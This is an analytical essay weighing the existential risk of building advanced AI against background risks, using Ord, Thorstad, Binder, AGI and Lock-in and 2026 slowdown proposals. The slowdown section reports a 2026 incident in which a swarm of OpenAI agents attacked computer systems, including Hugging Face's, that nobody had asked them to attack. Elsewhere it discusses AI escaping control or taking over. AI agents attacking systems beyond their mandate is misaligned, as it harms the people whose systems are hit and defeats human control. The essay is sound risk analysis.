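With Ord's numbers, mistakenly counting AI risk as part of the risk without advanced AI raises the threshold for acceptable AI risk from about 9% to 17% over a century, and from 60% to 84% over a millennium. The error is larger for people who are more worried about AI. If someone thinks AI has a 30% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century and all other dangers together have a 1% chance, gambling on AI would mean accepting a 30% risk to remove a 1% risk. Comparing the 30% with the total risk of about 31% would make the gamble look just worth taking.

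*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks, and to raise it otherwise. By Ord's estimates, AI accounts for slightly more existential risk than everything else combined.

Even the careful calculation's background figure of 0.09% a year may include some AI risk. The forum commentary on Ord's estimates points out that he does not define exactly what "unaligned AI" covers. It may not include people misusing obedient AI systems, or AI that destabilises nuclear deterrence. If some of that danger is instead counted under engineered pandemics, nuclear war or dystopia, the background risk without advanced AI would be lower than 0.09% a year.

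### If others will build it anyway

One reply is that nobody can choose a world without advanced AI, because if one company or country declines to build it, another will. This is a fair point for a single developer, which would then face danger from AI whatever it does, so including that danger in the risk it faces if it doesn't build AI is not simply double-counting. But the developer is then comparing its own AI with a rival's, not with a world without advanced AI.

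Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year and advanced AI would cut it to 0.01%. If a developer holds back, there is a 90% chance that a rival immediately builds AI, with a transition risk of 50%. Building first would stop the rival. Holding back then gives humanity an expected 4,600 years, while building gives 10,000 years multiplied by the chance of surviving the transition, so the developer should accept a transition risk of up to 54%. If holding back meant that nobody built AI, the threshold would be 90%. The threshold is lower with a rival because humanity has a good chance of getting the benefits of AI even if the developer holds back.

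If AI brought no lasting safety and the yearly risk stayed at 0.1%, the threshold would be zero when nobody else would build AI and 45% with the rival. The prospect of a rival can thus justify a large risk without the time-of-perils hypothesis, so it is no evidence that AI would make humanity safe. This justification also assumes that building first would stop the rival. If both go ahead, humanity may face two dangerous transitions.

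Humanity as a whole cannot give this reply, because it has no rival. If governments could agree on a halt and enforce it, the relevant comparison would again be with a world without advanced AI.

### Whether the background risk is rising

Bostrom writes in his 2026 paper that the existential risk humanity faces without superintelligence "looks set to increase" as powerful technologies other than AI emerge, though he gives no figure there. The usual examples of such technologies are synthetic biology and molecular nanotechnology.

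Some of the tournament's forecasts fit this expectation. Superforecasters put the chance of nuclear extinction at 0.001% by 2030, 0.01% by 2050 and 0.074% by 2100, so their implied yearly risk is about ten times higher in the second half of the century than in the years to 2030. The experts' implied yearly risk rises about threefold. Neither group expected much change in the number of warheads by 2040. Part of the rise may come from the question's deadlines, since a war in 2029 would have little time to reduce the population below 5,000 by 2030.

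In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord judged that climate risk had fallen since he wrote *The Precipice*, as projected emissions came down, and that nuclear risk had risen with international tension. He saw changes in both directions for pandemics, because COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses but had also sped up the development of vaccines and protective technology.

AI itself may be causing some of the increase. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, cites a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts estimated that AI capabilities would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.3% to 1.5%. These figures are for epidemics, not extinction. If advanced AI makes dangerous pathogens easier to create, the extra danger results from building it and belongs in the transition or post-transition risk. Danger from existing AI systems belongs in the background risk, because giving up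 superintelligence would not remove those systems.

A rising background risk strengthens the case for having advanced AI eventually more than the case for having it now. If the annual risk climbed steadily from 0.01% to 0.1% over a century, the chance of catastrophe in that century would be about 5.4%, compared with 1% if the annual risk stayed at 0.01%. Only about 0.4 percentage points of the 5.4% would fall in the first twenty years.

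## Whether advanced AI would make humanity lastingly safe

Even a high background risk supports building advanced AI only if AI would remove most of that risk for a very long time. Supporters of the time-of-perils hypothesis have proposed several ways this might happen, from cheap detectors for new diseases to institutions that never decay. How convincing these proposals need to be depends on how much safety the argument requires.

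### How far risk must fall, and how soon

Thorstad's model in *High risk, low reward* offers a way to calculate this. It works in centuries and gives the same value to every century that humanity survives. Let *R* be the risk of existential catastrophe per century during the perilous period, *N* the length of that period in centuries, and *S* the risk per century afterwards. The expected value of the future, in units of one present century, is

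(1 − (1 − *R*)^*N*) × (1 − *R*)/*R* + (1 − *R*)^*N* × (1 − *S*)/*S*.

The formula is a weighted average of (1 − *R*)/*R*, the value of the future if the danger never ended, and (1 − *S*)/*S*, its value if the danger were already over. The weight on the second value is humanity's chance of surviving the perilous period.

Thorstad sets *R*, the risk per century during the time of perils, at a pessimistic 20%. Suppose the risk later falls to 0.01% per century, which would make the future after the perils worth about 10,000 centuries. If the perils last two centuries, humanity has a 64% chance of surviving them, so its future is worth about 6,400 centuries today. If they last fifty centuries, the chance of surviving them is about one in 70,000, and the future is worth about 4 centuries, nearly all of which come from the perilous period itself.

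The table repeats the calculation for other cases. The figures in brackets are Thorstad's own and give the value of an action that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the peril | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 (1.6) | 35 (0.9) | 14 (0.4) | 5.1 (0.1) | 4.0 (0.1) |
| 0.1% | 641 (16) | 330 (8.3) | 111 (2.8) | 15 (0.4) | 4.0 (0.1) |
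| 0.01% | 6,401 (160) | 3,279 (82) | 1,077 (26.9) | 119 (3.0) | 4.1 (0.1) |

Each extra century of peril cuts humanity's chance of reaching safety by a fifth, while each tenfold fall in the later risk makes safety about ten times as valuable. If the peril lasts long enough, the level of later risk hardly matters, because humanity will almost certainly not survive to benefit from safety. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first has to survive a weekend, after which a long and happy life is likely, so she has good reason to spend heavily on staying alive. The second has to survive a year and will almost certainly die whatever he does, so he would do better to enjoy the days he has left.

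Thorstad was assessing the case for preventing catastrophes, which is strongest when the peril is short, whereas the case for accepting higher risk from AI is strongest when the peril would otherwise be long. Thorstad's 20% includes the risk from AI, so Ord's 8.7% a century for everything else fits better here. If AI would immediately lower the risk to the 0.01% level, the break-even risk is about 17% if the peril would otherwise have ended after two centuries, and about 99% if it would have lasted fifty centuries.

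The required fall in risk is also larger than it may sound. In Thorstad's model, cutting the risk in every future century by 90%, from 20% to 2%, raises the value of the future only from 4 centuries to 49. Going from Ord's 8.7% to 0.01% per century means cutting risk nearly 900-fold, to about one in a million per year.

Thorstad doubts that anything will soon bring existential risk down to a lasting low level. People who think the risk is high usually blame the destructive power of new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still, which might be a reason to expect the danger to grow. He examines growing wisdom, economic growth and space settlement as possible sources of safety and finds none of them sufficient. In a note, however, he sets aside the possibility that AI could end the perils, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage existential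 risk, because he considers the questions this raises too large for the paper. His scepticism lends some support to the premise that nothing but AI would bring safety soon, but it leaves open whether AI would.

### Better defences

Rethink Priorities quotes a forecast by the researcher Carl Shulman that the rate of existential catastrophe will probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Part of his reasoning is that wealth and advanced technology would protect people from natural disasters, and that cheap detectors, physical barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases. He also argues that countries that stayed out of a nuclear war could survive the nuclear winter, and that local production would let industry recover from a small remnant.

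Protection from natural disasters would contribute little, since Ord puts all natural risk at about one in ten thousand per century. Protection from engineered pandemics would contribute much more, because they make up over a third of Ord's non-AI total. But another third or so comes from dangers he calls unforeseen, and nobody can design a detector for those in advance. AI would have to find such dangers before anyone exploited them, and keep doing so for thousands of years.

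Defensive research can also create new dangers, as in Thorstad's example of asteroid deflection. People can stockpile food with existing technology, but complete protection would require the ability to divert a large asteroid. Mining companies and armed forces would also have uses for that ability, and some people who worry about existential risk, including Ord, think it would be more likely to send an asteroid towards the Earth than away from it. If so, more spending on safety would raise the risk.

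AI could make this problem worse by speeding up research of every kind. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse list new weapons of mass destruction among the challenges they expect from rapid AI-driven progress. An AI system might design a vaccine as fast as a pathogen, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to billions, whereas an attacker may need only one laboratory. Pathogen detectors in every airport and sewer would narrow this gap, but they would have to be in place before the first attack.

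An optimist can reply that engineers often make things, such as bridges and aircraft, hundreds of times safer, and that wealthier societies may buy more safety. A civilisation that is trying to survive should also be harder to break than an aircraft. These are good reasons to expect some fall in risk. But engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, and the air does not adapt to a new wing, whereas weapon designers study defences and look for ways around them. Defenders can learn from smaller attacks, but not from an existential catastrophe.

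### AI that stops hostile AI

Another item on Shulman's list is that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI, along with many other threats. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) describes how this might work. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The paper considers an institution that has uncontested economic and military dominance, at least for a time. The institution could manufacture loyal AI systems until they far outnumbered both humans and any other AI. It could then easily carry out whatever surveillance it needed to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving to settle space on their own.

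Aligning these guardian systems would be easier than aligning the first powerful AI. The institution would need only AI of roughly human ability. It could use slow and expensive methods, such as studying each system's reasoning in detail, because it could ban any faster competitor. It could also tolerate small errors, since a system that enforces a ban on certain weapons doesn't have to judge every borderline case exactly as its designers would.

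The first two of these three advantages depend on the institution already being dominant. The companies and governments that build the first powerful systems will be competing with one another, and they will want those systems to be as capable as possible. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that if people deploy AGI widely before solving alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. So their argument gives a reason to expect low risk once an aligned system dominates the world, but little reason to expect a lower risk from the transition itself.

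Even if every powerful AI system were aligned with its owner, the owners might still be enemies. Their systems could make the world safer in some ways, such as by improving surveillance for new diseases, and more dangerous in others, such as by making biological weapons cheaper and speeding up military escalation. The guardian argument doesn't apply to such a world unless one side wins or the rivals agree to share control.

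### Institutions that do not decay

Shulman also expects the world to settle eventually into a stable arrangement, perhaps with AI police systems that enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. No human institution has lasted nearly that long, but *AGI and Lock-in* argues that AGI would remove the main reasons institutions don't last.

The first requirement is a reliable memory of what the institution is for. Written documents cannot cover questions their authors never considered, but an institution could store a whole artificial mind that understands its purpose and ask it about new cases. Keeping several digital copies would also let the institution correct errors by following the majority. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that a majority is corrupted is about 0.03%, and with five copies it is about 0.001%. The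 institution would keep the copies far apart, since a single meteor could destroy several in one building. Only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack would then threaten all the copies.

Even with error correction, an AI system could change its goals because of something it learned. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the institution could restart an unaltered copy of the original system for every important decision, give several copies the evidence in different orders, and compare their conclusions. Less experienced systems would supervise more experienced ones, which the institution could regularly reset to a state it had already tested. At the extreme, it could ban any inquiry that seemed likely to change the systems' values.

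They also consider why governments have fallen. Foreign armies defeated some, including Nazi Germany. Leaders died, and their successors wanted different things. New technology changed people's values, and soldiers joined revolts or refused to put them down. A world government would have no foreign enemies, AI systems do not die of old age, and automated soldiers would not join a rebellion. Some of these changes may matter less than expected, though. An analysis by Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

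Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and about the power of a dominant institution, and somewhat less confident that AI systems would never drift from their goals. Alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are more confident about millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve that by giving up growth and new technology. These claims concern what would be feasible if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to build such an institution, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would. Cold Takes, in *Weak point in "most important century"*, concedes that lock-in, the idea that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, is among the weakest parts of its case that this century may be the most important ever.

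Finnveden and colleagues give some reasons to expect people to try to make the world lastingly stable. Groups with very different values might agree that certain disasters must never happen. They could jointly design an AI system to enforce a compromise, which would make it hard for either side to break its word. AI might also compress decades of political upheaval into a year or two, so leaders who wanted only to live out their own lives safely would have a reason to make the world much more stable. They could do this in stages, because people running an institution they expected to last for decades could use that time to work out how to make it last for centuries.

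The other argument is that if the world has a fixed chance of entering a stable state every year, it will eventually enter one. Existential catastrophe is also a state the world cannot leave, so lasting safety depends on which comes first. If the yearly chance of reaching lasting safety is *g* and the yearly background risk of existential catastrophe is *r*, the chance that safety comes first is *g*/(*g* + *r*). With *r* at 0.1%, that is about 91% if *g* is 1%, 50% if *g* is 0.1%, and 9% if *g* is 0.01%.

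The same formula describes a world without advanced AI, presumably with a smaller *g*. Someone who cares only about whether humanity reaches lasting safety should never accept a transition risk greater than the chance of failing without AI, *r*/(*g* + *r*). If humanity had a 0.1% chance each year of establishing a durable peace by ordinary politics, and *r* were also 0.1%, that person should refuse any transition risk above 50%, even if AI would make the survivors perfectly safe.

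### Settling space

A civilisation spread over many planets could survive the loss of one. For this reason, Sagan thought that every surviving civilisation would have to become spacefaring. The astronomer Milan Ćirković has argued that colonising space is the only viable way for humanity to survive in the long term. If five settlements each had an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all five in the same century would be 0.001%.

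The calculation fails for disasters that can spread from one settlement to another. If there is a 1% chance per century of such a disaster, no number of settlements will bring the total risk below 1%. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that most of the risk is of this kind. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions will almost never happen on two planets in quick succession, but they are a tiny part of the total. A superintelligent machine that had taken control of the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars, and someone who could infect everyone on Earth could probably also get the pathogen aboard a spacecraft.

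Settlements around distant stars would be better protected, since a warning sent at the speed of light might arrive years before a slower threat. Thorstad replies that humanity will need many millennia to spread that far, which is much too late if the peril has to end within a few centuries. AI that greatly accelerated technology might shorten the wait, although distance would still limit how soon settlers could arrive. Nearer settlements may also be more useful than Thorstad allows. People on Mars would have to live in sealed habitats and monitor their air closely. If a pathogen showed its effects within weeks, they would also have time to stop arriving ships.

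Independent settlements would also make treaties harder to enforce. The dominant institution in *AGI and Lock-in* has to prevent others from leaving its territory, because anyone beyond its reach could build the weapons it bans. Thorstad notes that some writers expect space settlement to increase existential risk by contributing to military conflict. A single institution would avoid this problem by sending out its own loyal AI systems, but the settlements would no longer be independent, and an error in the institution's goals could affect all of them.

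### Growing wiser

Sagan thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord develops the idea by treating humanity as a single agent in its youth, which may acquire civilisational virtues such as prudence, patience and unity even if individual people stay much as they are. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should increase dramatically or how it would reduce risk several hundredfold.

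Thorstad tests the idea on two of Ord's virtues, unity and patience. A united humanity would take account of everyone's interest in preventing extinction, whereas each country now counts only its own citizens. But a country with 5% of the world's people would see the population it cares about grow only twentyfold, so Thorstad concludes that unity could make existential risk at most twenty times as important to that country. The increase would be smaller for India and China, which each have more than 15%. Patience might come from citizens' assemblies or commissioners who speak for future generations. Such reforms have had some effect on climate policy, but Thorstad expects voters to reject any government far more patient than they are.

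The factor of twenty measures how much more governments would care, not how much the risk would fall. A single world government would have no other government to fight a nuclear war against, however little it cared about future generations. Several virtues could also reinforce one another, as Thorstad accepts in principle. Still, he is right that nobody has described a mechanism that would produce a very large and permanent fall in risk.

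AI might supply the missing mechanism, for example by advising governments or helping rivals reach verifiable agreements. People would then rely on AI advisers to be honest and competent, so this route would depend on alignment as much as the others do. It might require giving AI less power, because an adviser does not need to control an army.

### Whether the danger from AI comes only once

Developers will keep replacing AI systems with more capable ones, and a method that aligned one generation may fail on the next. If humanity had to live through five such replacements, each with a 10% chance of existential catastrophe, the total risk would be about 41%. Treating the danger from AI as a single transition risk, followed by a low *s*, leaves out the risk from later systems.

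That figure depends on the steps being independent. A 10% risk at each step can mean that each step has a separate 10% chance of failure, or that there is a 10% probability that the method doesn't work at all. In the second case, surviving the first step shows that the method works, and the total risk over five steps is still 10%. The actual risk is probably somewhere between the two cases. Evidence that an alignment method works should carry over to similar systems, but much less to far more capable ones. Misuse looks more like the first case, because new people gain access to the technology every year.

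The danger might also build up without a clear moment of failure. In an economy run by AI, people could lose control first and die out much later, as pollution or competition for resources made the Earth less habitable. *The Economics of p(doom)* covers part of this case, with extinction risk rising as such an economy's output grows. If an AI takeover led to a yearly extinction risk of 1%, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving the next ten years. Its survival would not show that the transition had succeeded, since on the usual definition a permanent loss of control is itself an existential catastrophe.

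A successful transition could also be undone. A nuclear war or a pandemic after the arrival of aligned superintelligence might kill most people and destroy the computers on which their AI ran, without causing extinction. The survivors' descendants would then have to rebuild their technology and develop superintelligence again. Let *q* be the chance that a successful transition is followed by such a setback, and suppose that each new attempt has the same transition risk *p*. The chance that one of the attempts ends in existential catastrophe is

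*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

With *p* at 10%, this comes to about 11% if *q* is 10% and 18% if *q* is 50%. Setbacks therefore raise the total only modestly unless they are common, but they make some lesser catastrophes more important. A 3% chance of a nuclear war that forced humanity to repeat a transition with a 10% risk would add 0.3 percentage points of existential risk, three times Ord's estimate of the total existential risk from nuclear war.

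Whether a second attempt would be as dangerous as the first depends partly on how much knowledge survived. Today's alignment research exists mainly in digital files and the memories of a few specialists. Solid-state drives can begin to lose data after a few years without power, and a recovered copy of an aligned system would be useless without working chips and compatible software. But the survivors would know that superintelligence was possible and have strong economic reasons to recover what their predecessors knew. The most important ideas might fit in a printed book. Advanced robots would also make a complete collapse less likely, since a pandemic cannot kill them and they need no food.

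Rethink Priorities lists other ways in which AI could fail to bring security. Each affects the break-even calculation differently:

- AI makes people richer but no safer. The post-transition risk then equals the background risk, and no transition risk is worth taking.
- AI speeds up dangerous technologies such as bioengineering more than it improves defences, so the post-transition risk is higher than the background risk.
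- Limited resources, or the difficulty of the problems themselves, prevent even an aligned AI from reducing the risk far enough before humanity goes extinct.
- Humanity survives this period with AI's help and fails at another great barrier later, which amounts to a second transition risk.
- Hostile aliens arrive before humanity has spread far enough to survive them. This sets a lower limit on the post-transition risk that AI may be unable to remove.

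Rethink Priorities thinks it reasonable to give a low probability to the strong version of the time-of-perils case, in which AI brings lasting safety and a vastly valuable future. That version also depends on claims about ethics and animal welfare. Rethink Priorities doesn't assign a probability to each premise, so its judgement doesn't show how likely the claim about lasting safety is on its own.

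### The price of security

An institution that could keep existential risk near zero for a million years could also preserve other things. The methods described in *AGI and Lock-in* would work equally well for a ban on certain weapons, a constitutional right to vote, reverence for a religion or the wishes of a small group of rulers. Finnveden and colleagues warn that a very stable institution with badly chosen and inflexible values could itself be an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracies among the challenges they expect.

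The weaknesses that AI would remove from institutions have often ended tyrannies. Dictators died, soldiers stopped obeying them, and foreign armies overthrew them. People living under bad rulers could therefore expect the rule to end eventually, but they might not be able to expect this under a ruler with loyal automated forces and no foreign rivals.

Any estimate of transition risk should include the chance that whoever controls advanced AI imposes a permanent dystopia. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI escapes human control and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of such a dystopia. The transition risk is then 28%. Someone willing to accept a risk of up to 20% who counted only the loss of control would wrongly conclude that the gamble was worth taking.

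Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Later generations could then correct mistakes, but they could also dismantle the institution. Suppose it keeps existential risk at 0.01% a century, but each century there is a 1% chance that voters abolish it and the risk returns permanently to 8.7%, Ord's figure for all risks except AI. The future is then worth about 110 centuries, compared with about 10,000 if nobody could ever abolish the institution.

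The argument for accepting a large risk from AI can also support accepting a large risk of tyranny. If an unchangeable institution had a 50% chance of being a permanent dystopia, and such a dystopia counted as worth nothing, the future under it would still have an expected value of about 5,000 centuries, far more than the 110 under the democratic version. But over the next hundred years, people would be almost certain to avoid existential catastrophe under the democratic version and would have only about a 50% chance under the unchangeable one.

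## Building now compared with building later

The break-even risk compares building advanced AI now with never building it, but hardly anyone proposes never building it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban, want a treaty of unlimited duration. But as Bostrom notes, they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to manage it. The practical question is usually when to build. A delay gives researchers time to lower the transition risk but also exposes humanity to the background risk for longer.

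### The rule for waiting

Binder's 2021 model weighs these two effects against each other. It assumes that the only thing that matters is whether humanity ends up safely on the other side of the transition. Suppose people launch a superintelligent system *t* years from now. For this to go well, humanity has to survive the background risk until then, which has a chance of e^(−*rt*), and then survive the launch. If *p*(*t*) is the transition risk for a launch in year *t*, the chance of success is

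e^(−*rt*) × (1 − *p*(*t*)).

Another year of waiting changes both factors. It lowers the first by a proportion *r*, which costs *r*(1 − *p*) in the overall chance of success, and it raises the second by however much the year's safety work lowers *p*. So waiting pays as long as

the fall in *p* over the next year > *r*(1 − *p*).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a transition risk of 10%, waiting another year is worth it if it removes more than 0.09 percentage points of transition risk. This threshold is slightly below 0.1 points because a background catastrophe only changes the outcome in the 90% of cases where the launch would have succeeded. The threshold falls to 0.05 points at a transition risk of 50% and 0.01 points at 90%, because humanity gives up less by waiting when AI is more dangerous. It can never be higher than the annual background risk, so a year that removes more than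 0.1 points is worth waiting for at any level of transition risk.

To find the best launch date, one needs to know how fast *p* falls. The simplest assumption is that each year of work removes the same proportion, λ, of whatever risk remains. The yearly fall is then λ*p*, and waiting stops paying when λ*p* = *r*(1 − *p*), which gives

*p* = *r*/(*r* + λ).

If *r* is 0.1% and λ is 10% a year, people should launch when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. If the only alternative is never to build AI, the break-even formula can instead give a threshold of nearly 100%.

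The table starts from a transition risk of 50% and shows the effect of making either input ten times lower. The last column gives the chance of surviving if people launch at the best moment, compared with 50% if they launch today.

| Background risk per year (*r*) | Safety progress per year (λ) | Launch when *p* reaches | Years of waiting | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.0% | 39 | 95% |
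| 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% | 62 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.1% | 170 | 77% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1.0% | 392 | 95% |

When background risk is lower, it is better to wait longer and launch more safely. Slower safety progress justifies a riskier launch, and here it also justifies a longer wait, because the risk takes so long to fall. When the starting risk is low, however, slower progress shortens the best wait. If the transition risk is already 10% and progress is only 1% a year, the best wait is less than ten years, and it raises the chance of survival from 90% to 90.05%.

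In the first row of the table, the best launch date is year 39, and launching too late is less harmful than launching too early. The chance of success is 91% for a launch in year 20 and 94% for a launch in year 60. A planner who is unsure of the numbers should therefore lean towards delay, provided that safety work continues throughout.

If the years before the launch also count and AI leaves some post-transition risk *s*, the launch point becomes (*r* − *s*)/(*r* + λ). This has the same form as Bostrom's formula for individual lifespans. If AI removed nine tenths of the background risk, the launch point in the first row would fall from 1.0% to 0.9%.

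### When safety progress stalls

The formula assumes that researchers can keep lowering the risk forever. If progress stops completely, waiting longer only adds background risk, so under the model it is best to launch at once, whatever risk remains. Suppose safety work can remove most of the risk but can never lower it below 20%. If *r* is 0.1% and the removable part falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the total risk reaches about 20.8%. The 1% figure therefore depends on the assumption that a 1% risk is attainable, and is not a general safety standard.

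In practice nobody would know whether a stall was permanent. Binder notes that his condition is only local, since the risk might fall again if people waited long enough after a period without progress. Suppose the transition risk has been stuck at 30%, and a discovery within twenty years might halve it. Waiting twenty years lowers humanity's chance of survival by about 2% of its value. Even if people launch at 30% when no discovery comes, waiting is better if the chance of a discovery is more than about 9%. A stall justifies launching only if people are fairly sure that research has run out of ideas, which is hard to establish in a young field.

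### Why the model says to launch eventually

Binder also shows that if the background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero, people should eventually launch the system however dangerous it is. Without a launch, their chance of survival falls toward zero over time, and any chance of safety is better than none. They should not wait so long that the chance of surviving the wait is lower than the chance of surviving a launch today. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, that limit is 693 years if today's transition risk is 50%, and about 4,600 years if it is 99%.

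This conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that a failed launch is no worse than extinction, since Binder leaves out outcomes involving vast suffering. The second is that background risk never falls below some fixed level above zero. People who expect humanity to become safer by means other than AI, as Sagan and Ord do, can reject the second assumption. If the yearly risk started at 0.1% and fell by 1% of itself each year, humanity would have about a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe forever without AI, so it should never launch a system whose risk stayed above roughly 10%.

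### How much a delay costs

A delay also postpones the benefits of AI. Bostrom now summarises *Astronomical Waste* (2003), his paper on the opportunity cost of slow technological development, as showing that very long delays can be right, from an impersonal standpoint, if they lower existential risk. Suppose a successful transition leads to a future of a billion years. Postponing that future by a year loses one year of it, while raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point adds ten million years in expectation.

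This comparison counts only lost time and assumes humanity is safe while it waits. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. The longest delay worth accepting for a one-point reduction in transition risk therefore drops from ten million years to about ten, or somewhat more if the transition is very dangerous. With the superforecasters' much lower estimate of non-AI risk, the longest delay is about 125 years. Someone who doubts that we live in a time of perils should therefore be extremely patient about AI, while someone who believes it should be moderately patient.

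That also helps explain how Bostrom could argue in the same year for building superintelligence as soon as possible, since the case for haste assumes fixed odds. If careful work improves the odds, even slowly, the loss from a few decades of delay is small.

*How do AI timelines affect existential risk*, Stephen McAleese's 2022 analysis, estimates this trade-off. McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. He chose 50% because he thought the risk would be at least 90% with no alignment research, while Ord's 10% estimate assumed that much more research would be done first. He then assumed that each year of research would reduce the risk by about one percentage point, so solving the problem would take about fifty years.

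He compared that one point with the yearly risk from nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural hazards. Using Ord's estimates, he put this risk at about 0.003%, some 300 times smaller. He concluded that if these were the only other dangers, humanity could delay superintelligence by a thousand years without much added risk.

Most of the other danger in Ord's list, however, comes from future technologies. Even if this danger is included and spread evenly over the century, a year of safety work reduces risk by about eleven times as much as a year's delay adds. But McAleese treats these dangers as one-time transitions, so delaying AI past one of them could add more risk than the average rate suggests.

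Suppose a new biotechnology will arrive in fifteen years and carry a 3% risk of catastrophe, which an aligned superintelligence could prevent. Other background risks total 0.1% a year, and safety work reduces the transition risk, meaning the risk of catastrophe from launching superintelligence, at a rate of 10% a year. If the transition risk starts at 10%, it will be about 2% by year fifteen, and it is best to launch just before the biotechnology arrives, since further waiting could remove only another 2 percentage points. If it starts at 50%, it will still be 11% in year fifteen, and people should accept the 3% risk from the biotechnology and keep waiting.

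McAleese would rather change the order in which technologies arrive than hurry AI. Following Bostrom's 2014 book, he proposes slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. If synthetic biology and nanotechnology were also delayed, AI could be delayed without exposing humanity to them. He admits that the necessary coordination may be hard to achieve.

A reviewer of the analysis objected to its assumption that progress is linear. The reviewer wrote that going from 50% to 49% is surely easier than going from 2% to 1%, unless the number of researchers grows exponentially. McAleese replied that he had expected more researchers, and more relevant research as superintelligence gets closer, to offset the diminishing returns. He later added an exponential curve to his graph.

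The best wait and the odds of survival depend a good deal on how the risk from AI falls over time. With a background risk of 0.1% a year and a linear fall in AI risk, the best choice is to wait the full fifty years, which gives humanity a 95% chance of survival. If each year instead removes 2% of the remaining AI risk, which is the same one percentage point in the first year, the best wait is about 118 years and the chance is only 85%. In both cases, waiting decades is better than launching at 50% risk.

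### The proposals of 2026 to slow down

Until recently, most discussion of the best launch date was theoretical. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons are that AI systems have begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in the summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over much of the internet.

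His plan has three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same kind of access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. He believes that if companies had an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities and spent it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

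At a background risk of 0.1% a year, a two-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about 0.2 percentage points. If the transition risk is 10%, the delay is worthwhile as long as it brings that risk below about 9.8%. With safety progress of 10% a year, the delay would bring it to 8.2%, a gain about ten times the loss from background risk. The delay would stop being worthwhile only if the background risk were above 1% a year, which is higher than any estimate in Ord's book or the forecasting tournament. People who disagree widely about the time of perils can therefore agree about a delay this short.

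It is harder to say how much two more years would improve safety. Amodei writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about aligning powerful ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He says today's models offer a great deal of insight. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he would use the extra time to run systems more carefully, work on alignment and interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), and develop better tests.

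Bostrom similarly argues that before AI with human-level abilities exists, safety researchers have to work on its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can probe the actual system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research, so he expects a burst of rapid progress, followed by diminishing returns. In Binder's model, λ would therefore change over time. With a transition risk of 20%, a year in which λ is 50% removes about 8 percentage points, and a year in which it is 5% removes about one. Both years add the same background risk, so people who can pause only briefly should do so during the productive period.

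In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, rejecting the view that AI is a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Binder's model also assumes that choices can reduce the risk, unlike the break-even formulas, which hold *p* constant. Among other rules, Amodei proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and is also postponing the main training of its next leading model by at least six weeks. Amodei says that no safety incident prompted the postponement, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.

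These measures would delay advanced AI by much less than a year or two. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from a model of AI progress by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
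| 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. All these figures are medians of wide ranges. At a background risk of 0.1% a year, even the longest of the delays, five months, lowers the chance of survival by only about 0.04 percentage points.

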